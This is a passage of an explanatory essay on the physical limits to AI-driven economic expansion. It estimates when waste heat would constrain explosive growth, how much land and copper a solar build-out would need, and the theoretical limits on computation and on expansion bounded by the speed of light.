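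The input-output tables are limited because they show averages for whole industries. A table can show how much equipment an average dollar of electronics requires, but not that the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single company, ASML. If robots took ten years to learn to make those machines, the supply of new chips could delay the whole industrial expansion. Binder's calculation assumes that this kind of skill comes with AGI. The person who crossposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) to the Effective Altruism Forum seems right in commenting that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

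### Waste heat

Even an economy with no slow steps would eventually have to stop doubling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also predicts that AI progress will reach limits.

On Earth, heat is one of the nearest limits. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts current energy use at 20 terawatts (trillion watts) and assumes it grows tenfold each century. At that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 400 years.

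Waste heat would cause trouble long before that. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so, ignoring feedbacks such as melting ice, the average surface temperature would be about

*T* = 288 × (1 + *H*/122,000)^(1/4)

where *T* is in kelvin, *H* is the added heat in terawatts, and 122,000 terawatts is roughly the sunlight Earth absorbs. At 1,500 terawatts, or 75 times today's energy use, the surface would warm by about 0.9°C. That much heat, about 3 watts per square metre, is comparable to the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap now, so it is a reasonable point at which to say that waste heat matters.

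The waiting time is ln(75) divided by the continuous growth rate. Tenfold growth in a century is a rate of 0.023 a year, which gives about 190 years. The table shows the waiting times for faster growth, assuming that energy use grows at the same rate as output.

| Growth in energy use | Years until waste heat matters | Years until it equals all incoming sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold per century | 190 | 390 |
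| 30% a year | 16 | 35 |
| Doubling every 26 months | 13 | 28 |
| Doubling every year | 6 | 13 |

The table suggests that growth could be explosive for about six to sixteen years before its heat became a serious problem, so the limit restricts how long explosive growth lasts but doesn't prevent it from starting. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues instead that thermodynamic constraints tighten so quickly that AI can't cause explosive growth at all. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) says that heat from computing is strictly proportional to its scale and speed. That holds only while the energy per operation stays the same, and ordinary chips could still become about 200 times more efficient.

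### Sunlight and metals

Solar power on the ground largely avoids the heat problem, because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the planet anyway. A hundredfold increase in energy use is physically possible this way, but it would need a lot of land. Panels that convert 20% of an average 200 watts per square metre would supply 40 watts, so they would have to cover about 50 million square kilometres, a third of Earth's land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would be enough, but its calculation assumes 500 watts from every square metre.

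The same calculation gives a copper requirement of 20 billion tonnes, about three times what geologists think exists in known and undiscovered deposits. The continental crust contains around 132 trillion tonnes of copper, so 0.015% of that would be enough if machines could extract it from ordinary rock. Mining poorer ores takes more energy and equipment, and engineers would probably switch to other metals for much of the work. A copper shortage would therefore make expansion more expensive well before stopping it.

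### The limits of computers and of space

Besides Landauer's limit on energy, physics limits how fast any computer can work and how much it can store. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics to argue that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. Jacob Bekenstein later showed that a region of a given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. For a kilogram in a sphere 20 centimetres across, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

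In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the top speed of a one-kilogram computer from its total energy:

*N* = 2*mc*²/(π*ħ*)

Here *m* is the mass, *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. The limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, against 10^15 for an H100. Nobody should expect to use most of that gap, because Lloyd's computer turns all its mass into energy and its memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees. Still, the limit is finite, whereas the simple growth equations go to infinity. Hutter concludes that the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but that today's computers are so far from the limits that the world could change beyond recognition before reaching them.

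Kelly argues more loosely that no physical quantity seems to be infinite, so intelligence probably isn't either, and that its maximum might not be far above the human level. Even if he is right, this matters little for cheap human-level thinking, which can expand by adding more minds.

More minds need more matter, and machines can't reach it faster than the speed of light. Hutter expects outward growth to end when machines have used up everything they can reach, but growth would slow long before then. Even an economy that expanded in every direction at the speed of light would reach a volume proportional to *t*³ after *t* years, so if matter were evenly spread, the economy's supply of it could grow by only 3/*t* a year. That is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years.

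The same reasoning rules out ordinary growth over long periods. Holden Karnofsky has popularised the argument that a growth rate of a few per cent can't last another ten thousand years. At 2% a year, output would be about 10^86 times as large by then. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to support about a million economies the size of today's. Most of those atoms would also be out of reach, because even light would cross only about a tenth of the Milky Way in that time. People might find ways to get more value from each atom, but surely not enough to sustain that growth.

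"Infinite expansion" can therefore mean only a very large rise that eventually levels off. Even within Earth's heat budget, computation could grow enormously. If computers alone produced the 1,500 terawatts of waste heat, and used the best chips that Ho and colleagues think ordinary transistors allow, they could perform about 4.4 × 10^29 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, that equals 440 trillion human brains, or 55,000 for every living person. (At Kurzweil's 10^16, it would be 5,500 per person.) Production of physical goods on Earth has much less room to grow, perhaps a hundredfold in energy terms, and an economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in under seven years. Solar farms in space could in principle capture over a billion times more energy, but they would have to be built first.
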